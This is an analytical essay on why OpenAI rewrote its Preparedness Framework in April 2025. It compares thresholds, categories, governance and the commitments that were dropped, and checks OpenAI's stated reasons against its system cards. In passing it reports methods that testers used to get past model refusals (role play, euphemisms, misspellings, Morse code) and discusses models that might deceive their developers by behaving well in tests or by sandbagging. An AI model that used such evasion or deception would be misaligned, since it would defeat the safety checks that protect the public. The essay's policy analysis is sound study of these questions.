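# Why OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and why it did so then

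## What is the Preparedness Framework, and what happened in the week it was rewritten?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its AI models for capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding what safeguards those models need. OpenAI issued a beta version on 18 December 2023. On 15 April 2025 it replaced the beta with Version 2, which changed the list of risks, the scale for measuring them and the test for whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the day before this change and the models o3 and o4-mini the day after.

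Policies of this kind are called frontier safety frameworks, "frontier" meaning models at or near the most capable at the time. In each one, a company makes a conditional promise. It names a few dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes how good a model would have to be at them for the danger to be serious. It tests new models against that threshold and commits to certain protections for any model that crosses it. OpenAI did not invent the format. In the beta it credited other organisations with publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, which is what the rival developer Anthropic calls its own framework, and in Version 2 it acknowledged borrowing from Anthropic and Meta.

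OpenAI adopted both versions of the framework voluntarily, and the April 2025 rewrite followed a procedure that OpenAI had written itself. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, OpenAI (2023) presented the coming framework alongside its progress on voluntary safety commitments it had made that July, and the beta text also links the framework to those commitments. Legal requirements came later. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

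### The 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dealt with "catastrophic risk". OpenAI meant by this any risk that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage or lead to the severe harm or death of many people, existential risk included. It tracked four categories:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion, meaning a model's power to change what people believe or do
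- model autonomy, which took in a model's ability to copy itself, survive without human help and carry out AI research

OpenAI also promised a standing search for "unknown unknowns", dangers that the list had missed.

Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. On the scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for example, a model at Low is about as useful to a would-be attacker as textbooks and a search engine. At Medium, it gives real help to experts trying to create a known threat. At High, someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could create a known threat with the model's help, or an expert could develop a new kind. At Critical, anyone could create a known threat with the model's help, an expert could develop something as deadly and as easily transmitted as the worst known biological agents, or the model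 could run the whole production cycle through laboratory equipment with no human involved. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

OpenAI planned to record the results in a scorecard with two marks for each category. The pre-mitigation mark recorded how dangerous a model was without safeguards. To see the worst case it knew of, OpenAI intended to test versions it had trained further for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation mark came from running the same tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to repeat the tests often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute (roughly, the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled.

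OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score, measured with safeguards on, was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. A model that scored High without safeguards could therefore still be released if safeguards lowered its score to Medium. OpenAI noted that restricting the release to trusted parties might itself count as a sufficient safeguard. A pre-mitigation score of High also required OpenAI to tighten its security, so that nobody could steal the model and run it without its safeguards.

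OpenAI included a hypothetical case to show how the process works. In it, the Preparedness team, the staff who ran the tests, finds that a newly trained model scores High on persuasion and reports this to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee. The committee's chair accepts the finding, which blocks release of the unprotected model and triggers extra security. The team proposes safeguards, the committee agrees, the company's leadership approves and the board of directors lets the decision stand. In further tests, the model scores Medium with the safeguards in place. An outside auditor confirms this, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and OpenAI releases the model.

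### The 2025 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the term catastrophic risk with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures for every release the framework covers, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe by the definition above, and it must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with the tools of, say, 2021. It must also be either immediate once it happens or impossible to remedy.

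Capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but fail one of the criteria can become Research Categories. OpenAI promises to study how the harm might occur and to develop better tests, but it does not set High and Critical thresholds for these categories. The old categories map onto the new ones as follows.

| 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity (Tracked) |
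| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical (Tracked); nuclear and radiological (Research) |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement (Tracked); long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation (Research) |

Two other Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, had no headings of their own in 2023. Sandbagging is when a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the short post that accompanied the new text, assigned persuasion to other policies, including restrictions on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning.

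OpenAI kept two of the four levels, High and Critical, and redefined both. High now means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. Critical means that it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. In AI self-improvement, a model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

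A High model needs adequate safeguards before release and appropriate security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. In April 2025, OpenAI said it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework again before it had one. That forecast was nearly right. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new rewrite was under way, after an unreleased model, Astra, had neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model, in terms that closely follow the 2025 definition.

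OpenAI changed its test for release along with the levels. Previously, it checked whether a model's score had dropped to Medium with safeguards in place. It now assesses separately what the model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough, with a report on each.

Testing begins with scalable evaluations, automated tests that serve as proxies for a capability threshold and can be repeated for every covered model. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which replaced the scorecard. The SAG reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is insufficient to decide, the SAG can ask for a deep dive, a slower study to check the automated results, for instance by having experts attack the model or by running a trial in a biology laboratory.

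If the model has crossed a threshold, the committee also needs a Safeguards Report. This identifies how the planned release could lead to severe harm, including through deliberate misuse by a customer and harmful action by the model on its own. It matches each of these risks with protections, gives evidence of how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

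All this applies only to covered releases. These include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, and any agentic system (a model that carries out a series of actions with tools and little human direction) that substantially raises the limit of what OpenAI's models can do, even if only employees use it. A significant change in how customers can use an existing model may also count. Incremental updates and smaller models derived from larger ones count only if their capabilities jump unexpectedly. The SAG settles doubtful cases. OpenAI also promised in its April post to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", which it normally does in a system card, a public safety report that accompanies a model. Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI decides that a model is a frontier model.

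### Who decides

The SAG advises OpenAI's leadership but has no veto. OpenAI wrote in both versions, in almost the same words, that leadership can decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair and, under the 2025 version, makes every final decision, including whether to release a model and how much remaining risk to accept.

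The board of directors sits above them. In the 2025 version, the board's Safety and Security Committee handles oversight. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse leadership's decisions. This is close to the 2023 arrangement, but the 2025 text omits two provisions. Under the 2023 version, leadership was to consult the board when appointing the SAG, and the board was to receive the relevant documents without having to ask for them.

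Changes to the framework go through the same process. Under the 2023 rules, a team that wanted to change the framework had to submit the proposed wording with the evidence for and against it. The SAG would assess the case, leadership would decide, and the board could overrule the decision. If OpenAI followed this procedure, the chief executive or a delegate, who also decides on product launches, made the final decision to adopt Version 2. The 2025 version keeps a shorter form of this process and adds a promise to review the framework at least once a year.

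### The week of the change

GPT-4.1 is the largest in a family of three models that OpenAI offered only through its API, which developers use to build its models into their own software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that the model completed 54.6% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real-world software repairs, compared with 33.2% for the older GPT-4o, and that it could take in up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once.

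The other two, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through a long chain of thought before answering. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) called o3 its most powerful reasoning model and o4-mini a smaller one optimised for speed and cost. Both could search the web, run code or analyse an image during a task without a user telling them when.

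The dates, all in April 2025, are these:

- 11 April: Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a report by the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days.
- 14 April: OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, without a system card. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, a weblog post of the same day, recorded that the models had appeared that morning.
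- 15 April: OpenAI published the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, with its reasons for the update in the introduction.
- 16 April: OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini. It announced that it had evaluated both under the updated framework and that both remained below the High threshold in all three Tracked Categories.

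## What reasons did OpenAI give?

OpenAI explained the rewrite in three places on 15 April 2025. The introduction to the new framework lists four reasons under the heading "Why we're updating the Preparedness Framework". A change log at the back lists twelve changes, some with a short explanation. The blog post announcing the framework gives another account. The three overlap but differ in emphasis, and the four reasons in the introduction do not include the "sharper focus" on severe risks that OpenAI advertised in the post.

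### The four reasons in the framework

OpenAI introduced the four reasons as ways in which its "environment is changing", which suggests outside pressure. But two of them, stronger models and more frequent releases, were largely OpenAI's own doing.

**Stronger models need planned safeguards.** OpenAI wrote that it had so far relied on its models not being capable enough to be dangerous. In its tests, even its most advanced models, without safeguards, fell short of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. But it said it was "on the cusp" of increasingly agentic systems that could do new science and that "will soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". Once models are that capable, safety depends on safeguards, and OpenAI argued that building reliable ones takes more planning and coordination across the company than measuring capabilities does.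 This argument rests on a forecast, and OpenAI did not put a date on "soon" or say which dangerous ability it expected first.

**More frequent releases need tests that scale.** OpenAI wrote that it could develop and release better models "more often than ever". It credited advances in reasoning, which can produce new capabilities with less training than earlier methods required. Slow, expert-led testing of each model becomes hard to sustain if better models arrive more often, so OpenAI paired scalable evaluations with periodic deep dives. Release dates can show whether OpenAI was releasing models faster, but not whether automated tests are an adequate substitute for expert testing.

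**Sharing methods matters more when there are more developers.** OpenAI wrote that as more companies produced frontier models, it became more important for all of them to contribute to common work on safety. This work included adapting safety methods to reasoning models and agentic systems, and promoting protective measures as frontier AI spreads. That is a reason to publish but not obviously a reason to change any rule, since OpenAI could have shared its latest thinking in a paper and left the framework alone.

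**OpenAI and the field have more experience.** OpenAI said that a year of work on safety frameworks, at the company and elsewhere, had given it "greater clarity on how to prioritize and approach categories of risk". It credited its own threat modelling (working out how a capability could lead to harm), new tests, outside consultation, published research and other companies' updated frameworks. This reason explains little without the specific lessons, because experience could lead to almost any change.

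This reason has a longer public record than the other three. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was working on a revised framework for release later that year. It cited insights from "real-world testing, expert feedback, and emerging research" and promised refinements to its risk thresholds and mitigation strategies. The announcement was only a few lines long and did not mention faster releases, the number of developers, or models close to causing severe harm.

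None of the four reasons refers to a particular model, test result or incident. OpenAI did name a model, Astra, and an incident, the Hugging Face breach, when it explained the 2026 revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### The blog post

OpenAI took a calmer tone in the post, where it described the rewrite as a set of "targeted improvements" that reflected what it had learned from its own testing, outside experts and the field. Experience, the last of the four reasons in the framework, became the main one. OpenAI also repeated the point about reasoning models. It added that it could sometimes improve a model "without major new training runs" and had already built a growing suite of automated tests to keep up.

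OpenAI's announcement left out the warning that dangerous capability was near, and said instead that as models improved, safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". This matters for the timing because a company needs new rules quickly if dangerous models are imminent, but can write up a year's lessons at any time. The warning was on the third page of the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) quoted it the same day, so OpenAI was not hiding it.

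In the framework, OpenAI gave the growing number of developers as a reason to share methods. In the post, under the heading "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape", it drew a different conclusion, writing that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Another reason OpenAI gave, near the top of the post, was a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The closest match in the framework is a footnote to the definition of severe harm, where OpenAI explained that it had set a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, similarly told Axios that the changes would shift effort towards safeguards against the most severe risks. She added that the framework was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

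Severity was in practice an important fifth reason, because OpenAI relied on its definition of severe harm when it removed persuasion from the framework. But severity cannot explain why OpenAI changed course in 2025, because the 2023 version was already limited to catastrophic risk, with the same threshold for economic damage. The new element was the set of five criteria for deciding which risks to track.

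OpenAI also claimed in the post to have set "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. This is hard to confirm, because OpenAI promised in the framework to choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be, but did not specify any levels of effectiveness. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, thought the new structure more sensible than the old and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that safeguards work.

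### The change log

At the start of the change log, OpenAI said it aimed to reflect what it had learned and to update its processes for the next generations of highly capable models. Some of the explanations in the log's entries are more concrete than any of the four reasons.

OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is plausible because, under the 2023 rules, Medium was the highest level at which a model could be released, but moving from Low to Medium triggered nothing. OpenAI also called its old post-mitigation tests a "flawed approach", which is its clearest admission in the three texts that part of the 2023 version was a mistake.

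OpenAI's explanation for dropping safety drills is weaker. It wrote that it was moving to the "more durable approach" of continuous red-teaming, in which people attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. But in 2023 OpenAI had planned to hold at least one drill a year to rehearse the company's response to a fast-moving emergency, including how that response would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Red-teaming does not test how managers would make decisions in such an emergency.

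Four of the twelve entries begin with "clarify", but OpenAI did more than clarify in two of them, which cover the new way of judging safeguards and the clause on rivals' releases. That clause had no counterpart in the 2023 version.

### Matching reasons to changes

OpenAI did not say which reason led to which change. The pairings below follow OpenAI's wording where it described a reason and a change in the same terms. The other pairings are inferences from the content.

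| Reason | Changes it could justify | Kind of claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, more agentic models will need planned safeguards | Safeguards Reports; safeguard guidelines for each risk; separate protections against misuse and against misaligned models | Forecast, based on a claim of fact about existing models | OpenAI's test results up to April 2025; how soon a model reached High |
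| More frequent releases need tests that scale | Scalable evaluations, with deep dives as a check | Fact about pace; judgement that automated tests suffice | Release dates; time spent on testing; whether automated and expert tests agree |
| More developers make sharing methods important | Publishing detailed examples of safeguards; possibly the clause on rivals | Fact about the number of developers; judgement about what follows | Number of frontier developers; what OpenAI shared and whether others used it |
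| OpenAI and the field have more experience | Criteria for tracking risks; two levels instead of four; separate assessment of capabilities and safeguards | Fact about the past; judgement about its lessons | Problems OpenAI met under the 2023 version; other companies' frameworks |
| The most severe risks deserve the most attention (post and footnote only) | Removal of persuasion | Judgement about priorities | Whether OpenAI applied its criteria in the same way to every risk |

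Some changes fit more than one row. OpenAI may have introduced Safeguards Reports because it expected dangerous models, or because Anthropic's policy had something similar. The second reason could explain the reports even if OpenAI's forecast turned out to be wrong.

### Changes that no stated reason covers

By the day after publication, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that have had extra training for a particular task. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported his objection. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote on X. He was still "overall happy" to see the update, and noted that nobody had strictly required OpenAI to do the work.

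The texts largely support his claim. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised unconditionally to test models fine-tuned (trained further) for misuse, because such training might bring out hidden abilities. In the 2025 version, it mentioned fine-tuning as a way of testing capabilities only once, in brackets. It said that it would tailor its tests to the access it expected people to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train it further.

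So OpenAI kept its promise to test fine-tuned versions of models whose weights it releases, but dropped the general promise for models it keeps on its own servers, such as GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A partial exception may apply when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an existing model, since that may count as a new release under the framework. OpenAI should then test fine-tuned versions too, because testing is meant to reflect the access users are expected to have, though the framework does not say this explicitly.

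OpenAI still promised to test a version of each model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, using the best available supporting software. These tests show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but not how much more it could do after extra training in a field such as virology.

One argument for the change is that someone who can only send a model questions cannot fine-tune it, so a test with fine-tuning would overstate what that person could do. But OpenAI also uses the results to decide how tightly to guard the weights, and anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model. A model that reaches High only after fine-tuning might never trigger the stricter security.

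OpenAI made neither argument in the change log and did not say there that it had narrowed a promise. The change belongs in the entry on how OpenAI draws out a model's full abilities, but there OpenAI says only that it is providing "more detail" and will "consider a range of techniques".

OpenAI may have dropped a commitment it was not following. Adler (2025), in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, had praised OpenAI as the only company to make this commitment, but could not tell from its public reports whether it was following it. OpenAI did later apply the condition it kept. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether hostile fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, to the High level. The tests covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not AI self-improvement.

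Other 2023 commitments also disappeared or shrank without an entry in the change log:

- **Testing during training.** OpenAI had promised tests before, during and after training, with the doubling of effective compute as one trigger. In 2025 it dropped that trigger and promised to choose a point during development for the framework to cover if its forecasts suggested a severe risk. The argument about reasoning models might explain this, since a model that improves without much extra training can slip past a compute trigger, but OpenAI did not say so.
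- **Outside audits.** In 2023 OpenAI wrote that independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations, at intervals set by the SAG or on request. In 2025 it promised outside evaluation only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible".
- **Monthly reports.** The Preparedness team was to report every month to the SAG, leadership and the board, unless they changed the interval. The 2025 version contains no such schedule.
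- **Unknown unknowns.** OpenAI listed the new Research Categories in the change log, but not the end of its standing search for dangers that nobody had yet named.

Experience could in principle explain any of these, but OpenAI named no lesson that would explain them. OpenAI introduced the list with the words "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete, and the omissions do not prove that it was hiding anything. It also left out at least one addition that reflects well on it, a promise to track and investigate employees' reports that the company had broken its own framework.

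## What had OpenAI learned from using the 2023 version?

OpenAI used the 2023 version for almost sixteen months before replacing it. In its April 2025 post, OpenAI named six launches for which it had published results under the framework: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Operator is an agent that works in a web browser, and deep research searches the web in many steps and writes a report. Some of the system cards for these launches contain problems that the new version set out to fix, as we would expect if experience was a real reason for the rewrite. However, one of the lessons OpenAI drew conflicts with its own system cards.

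### What OpenAI had practised

In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) rated the model Medium in two of the four categories. It rated o3-mini Medium in three, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates deep research Medium in all four.

| Launch | Cybersecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
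| o3-mini | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity, so the earlier GPT-4o and Operator were rated Low at most. The 2023 rules barred the release of any model rated above Medium with safeguards in place, so none of the six launches can have been rated that high. OpenAI said that none of them posed severe risks even without safeguards.

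This limited what OpenAI could have learned from experience. It had tested and rated models, but it had not yet had to hold back a dangerous one, secure its weights or decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. The framework exists to guide those decisions, and much of the 2025 version is about them.

OpenAI had learned a good deal about testing. By the time of o1, its staff were using "indicators", test scores that suggested a model might have reached a given level. When a model met or neared one, the SAG investigated further before deciding. The scalable evaluations in the 2025 version work in almost the same way, so that part of the new framework largely wrote down what OpenAI already did.

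OpenAI had also found that test scores could overstate or understate what a model could do. When it tested deep research on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text, the model looked up published solutions to some of them. Excluding those attempts lowered its success rate on university-level challenges from 56.8% to 39%.

o1's test scores may have been too low. METR tested an early version of the model and estimated that about 70% of its failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model had not used the tools correctly. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the model did "unreasonably poorly" on many of OpenAI's tests, and that OpenAI had not run most of them on the version customers received. OpenAI described the version it tested as "near-final".

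OpenAI didn't mention either problem when it explained the rewrite. But in the 2025 version it told the SAG to consider the scores and also how robust the test methods were, which is a sensible response to both problems.

### Low and Medium

OpenAI's claim that the two lower levels "were not operationally involved" in its work fits the 2023 rules but is hard to reconcile with the system cards.

In the o1 card, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards with a focus on weapons and persuasion "given these risks recently rose to Medium". The changes included new policies for refusing weapons questions and refusals for political persuasion tasks. In the deep research card, OpenAI again gave the Medium ratings as a reason for stronger safeguards. Under the heading "Implications of Medium Risk", it wrote that more evaluation, monitoring and mitigation were needed because of the model's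 hacking results. It also planned to build a realistic practice network, because capture-the-flag challenges are single, tidy tasks, unlike real attacks.

OpenAI may have meant only that no formal duty depended on these levels. But Medium had served as an early warning, and the 2025 version has no level that does this. If a model made the same step in cybersecurity as deep research did, its official rating would stay at below High, and readers would have to find the change in the test scores.

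Zvi regretted the loss of the lower levels for a similar reason. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he wrote that the scale had helped him compare models and ask how dangerous Medium was. He had used it with decimals, placing the November 2023 version of GPT-4 at about 2.1 out of 4 for cybersecurity. He conceded that the lower levels could look useless, since any decent model was by then at least Medium and everyone accepted the release of Medium models.

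The better argument for removing Medium is that it had become too broad. In biology, o1 and deep research were both rated Medium, although OpenAI thought deep research was close to High. Once a model is rated Medium in every category, the scale can't show further progress until the model reaches High in one of them. That is a good reason to replace Medium with finer levels, but OpenAI removed it without replacing it.

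### Scores after safeguards

OpenAI ran its tests both with and without safeguards, as the 2023 version required. One pair of results in the deep research system card shows why OpenAI later called this approach flawed.

The test consists of long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI designed the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience with dangerous biological agents, and used another model to grade the answers against a rubric. Without safeguards or web access, deep research scored above 20% on every stage. With safeguards, it scored 0% on the four stages after ideation because it refused to answer.

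This result confirms that deep research refused when a tester asked plainly, but not what would happen if someone disguised the request. The score on such a test is roughly *a* × *q*, where *a* is the share of questions the model answers and *q* is the average quality of those answers. If the model refuses everything, *a* is 0, so the score is 0 whether *q* is 20% or 90%. Under the 2023 rule, that score makes the danger look as if it has gone away.

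To judge that risk, OpenAI would need to know how often a disguised request works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In a contest that OpenAI ran with the security company Gray Swan, 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded. At that rate, someone who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of at least one success.

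This is only an illustration. The contest was about violence and self-harm, and refusals on biology may be harder to break. Real attempts are also not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and OpenAI can ban them. But a model with a *p* of 6% and one with a *p* of zero could both score 0% on the plain test.

The contest also showed that o1's safeguards had hidden its ability without removing it. Attackers succeeded slightly more often with o1 than with the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI attributed to the longer and more detailed answers o1 gave once attackers had got past its refusals.

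OpenAI had direct evidence of weak refusals in deep research too. Testers it had asked to attack the model got past some refusals with role play, euphemisms, deliberate misspellings and Morse code. When OpenAI tested the model on the hardest conversations from earlier attacks on o3-mini, it responded safely only half the time. A perfect record on plain questions is therefore poor evidence of how a model will handle hard ones. But those conversations covered subjects such as crime, self-harm and hate, so they do not show that the biology refusals would have failed.

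With safeguards, deep research's biology scores ranged from 0% to 90%, depending largely on whether the questions looked dangerous enough to refuse. With safeguards and web access, it scored 55% on questions about fixing virology experiments, compared with 62% without safeguards. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, it scored 90% either way.

OpenAI had partly stopped relying on these scores before it changed the rule. For o1, the SAG gave the safeguarded model the same ratings as the unprotected one, "to err on the side of caution", except on nuclear and radiological weapons. Nine experts tested whether o1 without safeguards could help to build such weapons, and after review, they and their colleagues rated 10 of 42 conversations Medium and the rest Low. OpenAI rated the safeguarded model Low for this part of the category because it refused all the worrying prompts,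 an inference OpenAI later rejected.

The record supports this lesson better than the other two, but OpenAI hardly needed a year of testing to learn it. The 2023 version listed "jailbreak monitoring" as existing safety work, so OpenAI already knew that users could get past models' refusals. OpenAI also promised to test safeguarded models in the "worst known case", which could have meant attacking their safeguards. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called the old approach "deeply confused" because safeguards usually work when someone simply asks the question, but users can get around them.

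OpenAI fixed the flaw before it could do much harm. A model that scored Medium without safeguards could be released whatever its score with safeguards, so that second score would first have mattered when a model reached High without them. Under the old rule, OpenAI could then have released that model on the basis of zeros on the tests run with safeguards.

### Safety drills and other promises

OpenAI had planned yearly safety drills, and sixteen months was long enough for at least one. In the change log, OpenAI did not say whether it had held any or what it had learned from them. It also announced a switch to continuous red-teaming there, which is a change of priority rather than a finding from experience.

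OpenAI kept the procedure that the drills would have rehearsed. Under both versions, if a severe risk develops quickly, the SAG can consider a report urgently and its chair can coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. If drills had shown that this procedure was reliable, OpenAI would have had a good reason to hold fewer of them, but it did not claim that they had shown this.

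OpenAI may simply have learned that it had not kept several of its other 2023 promises. Stein-Perlman wrote that it had ignored its commitments to get outside audits, search for unknown unknowns and test models fine-tuned for misuse. He called the new wording on outside evaluation "weaker but more honest". He did not mind losing the commitment on unknown unknowns, which he thought had never made sense.

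The o1 card makes the charge about audits plausible but does not settle it. METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, tested o1, and so did the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. But in 2023 OpenAI had made the more specific promise that outsiders would check its own ratings by repeating the tests or reviewing the methods. The card did not include the institutes' results, and METR lacked information about how OpenAI had trained the model to use tools.

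The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. In the o1 system card, OpenAI listed "custom model training" among the methods it had used to bring out a model's abilities. But in the card's tests of laboratory tasks, such as ordering DNA, OpenAI labelled only the older GPT-4o as fine-tuned. For deep research, OpenAI described its methods in a nearly identical sentence that omitted custom training.

A company that finds it isn't keeping a promise can make its policy more accurate by dropping the promise, or it can start keeping it. OpenAI's experience can explain why it chose to drop promises only if it found that the promised work was impractical or useless. OpenAI did not say that it had found this.

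### What OpenAI took from Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI credited the wider field as well as its own experience. In two footnotes to the 2025 version, it wrote that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework had "informed in part" its five criteria for tracking a risk.

Both are central to the new version. OpenAI had found through its own testing that comparing scores with and without safeguards was a weak method, but Anthropic already had a structure for judging capabilities and safeguards separately.

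The case for the criteria is less clear. Zvi traced one of them, the requirement that a harm be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, to Meta. He agreed that a harm is less urgent if people can deal with it after it begins. But he had criticised Meta for the idea, and he thought it worked badly for persuasion, because people whom a model has already persuaded may not want to undo the harm. None of the problems in the o1 or deep research card is an obvious reason to add this criterion.

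The criterion that a risk be measurable has better support in OpenAI's experience. OpenAI warned that it could not fully test whether o1 and deep research could help with nuclear weapons without access to classified information, and said it would need to work with the US Department of Energy. In 2025 it gave the same difficulty as a reason for moving nuclear and radiological threats to the Research Categories.

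### A better question with no fixed pass mark

Stein-Perlman preferred the new structure but found its standards vague. He pointed out that the main requirement for a High model, to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, could apply at any level of danger, so it does not define what a High model in particular needs. The biology threshold is also vague, because OpenAI did not say whether a model must help nearly all novices create a weapon or only one in ten thousand.

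Stein-Perlman's sharpest criticism was of the safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI suggested that it might show a model to be safe by attacking it in tests or by pointing to the good behaviour of earlier models. He replied that a model trying to deceive its developers could behave well in tests and cause harm only rarely, after release, in which case even a long clean record would be weak evidence that it was safe.

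OpenAI partly answered this in the 2025 text, which said that its examples of safeguards were illustrative and that many of the techniques needed further research. Leaving the pass marks for later is reasonable while the science is young, and a fixed number written in 2025 might have become outdated, as the 2023 scores did. But it also means that OpenAI sets the pass marks when it has a product waiting for release.

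Zvi called the new approach "a rather large retreat on the commitments", because the old protocol had clearly barred the release of a model still rated High after safeguards. He then admitted that little had changed in practice, since both versions let OpenAI release a High model once safeguards had dealt with the risk. The rewrite did change how an outsider could catch OpenAI breaking its own rule. In 2023 the limit was a published rating of Medium, which anyone could check even though the tests behind it were poor. In 2025 OpenAI promised to publish information about the safeguards on any High model, but it may summarise or redact this, and it did not promise to publish the thresholds those safeguards must meet.

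## Were models being released faster, and was there time to test them?

OpenAI was right that it was releasing better models "more often than ever." But the faster pace does not explain why testers had so little time, because OpenAI had already squeezed the tests of GPT-4o into a week in spring 2024, when its main releases were still about six months apart.

### The release dates

The table covers OpenAI's main releases from GPT-4 to o3, including the six launches OpenAI listed when it announced the new framework. It leaves out most smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini.

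| Release | Date | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 237 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 189 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 8 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 46 |
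| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 2 |

Releases up to GPT-4o were 213 days apart on average, and those from GPT-4o to o3 were 42 days apart. The second figure overstates the change because it includes two products built on other models (Operator and deep research), a small model (o3-mini), and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not count as a frontier model. Without those four, the average gap was about 85 days, so the pace still more than doubled.

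The pace of releases then held roughly steady. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. From o3 to GPT-5.2, its main models came an average of 80 days apart. By September 2026 OpenAI had reached Astra, its first Critical model.

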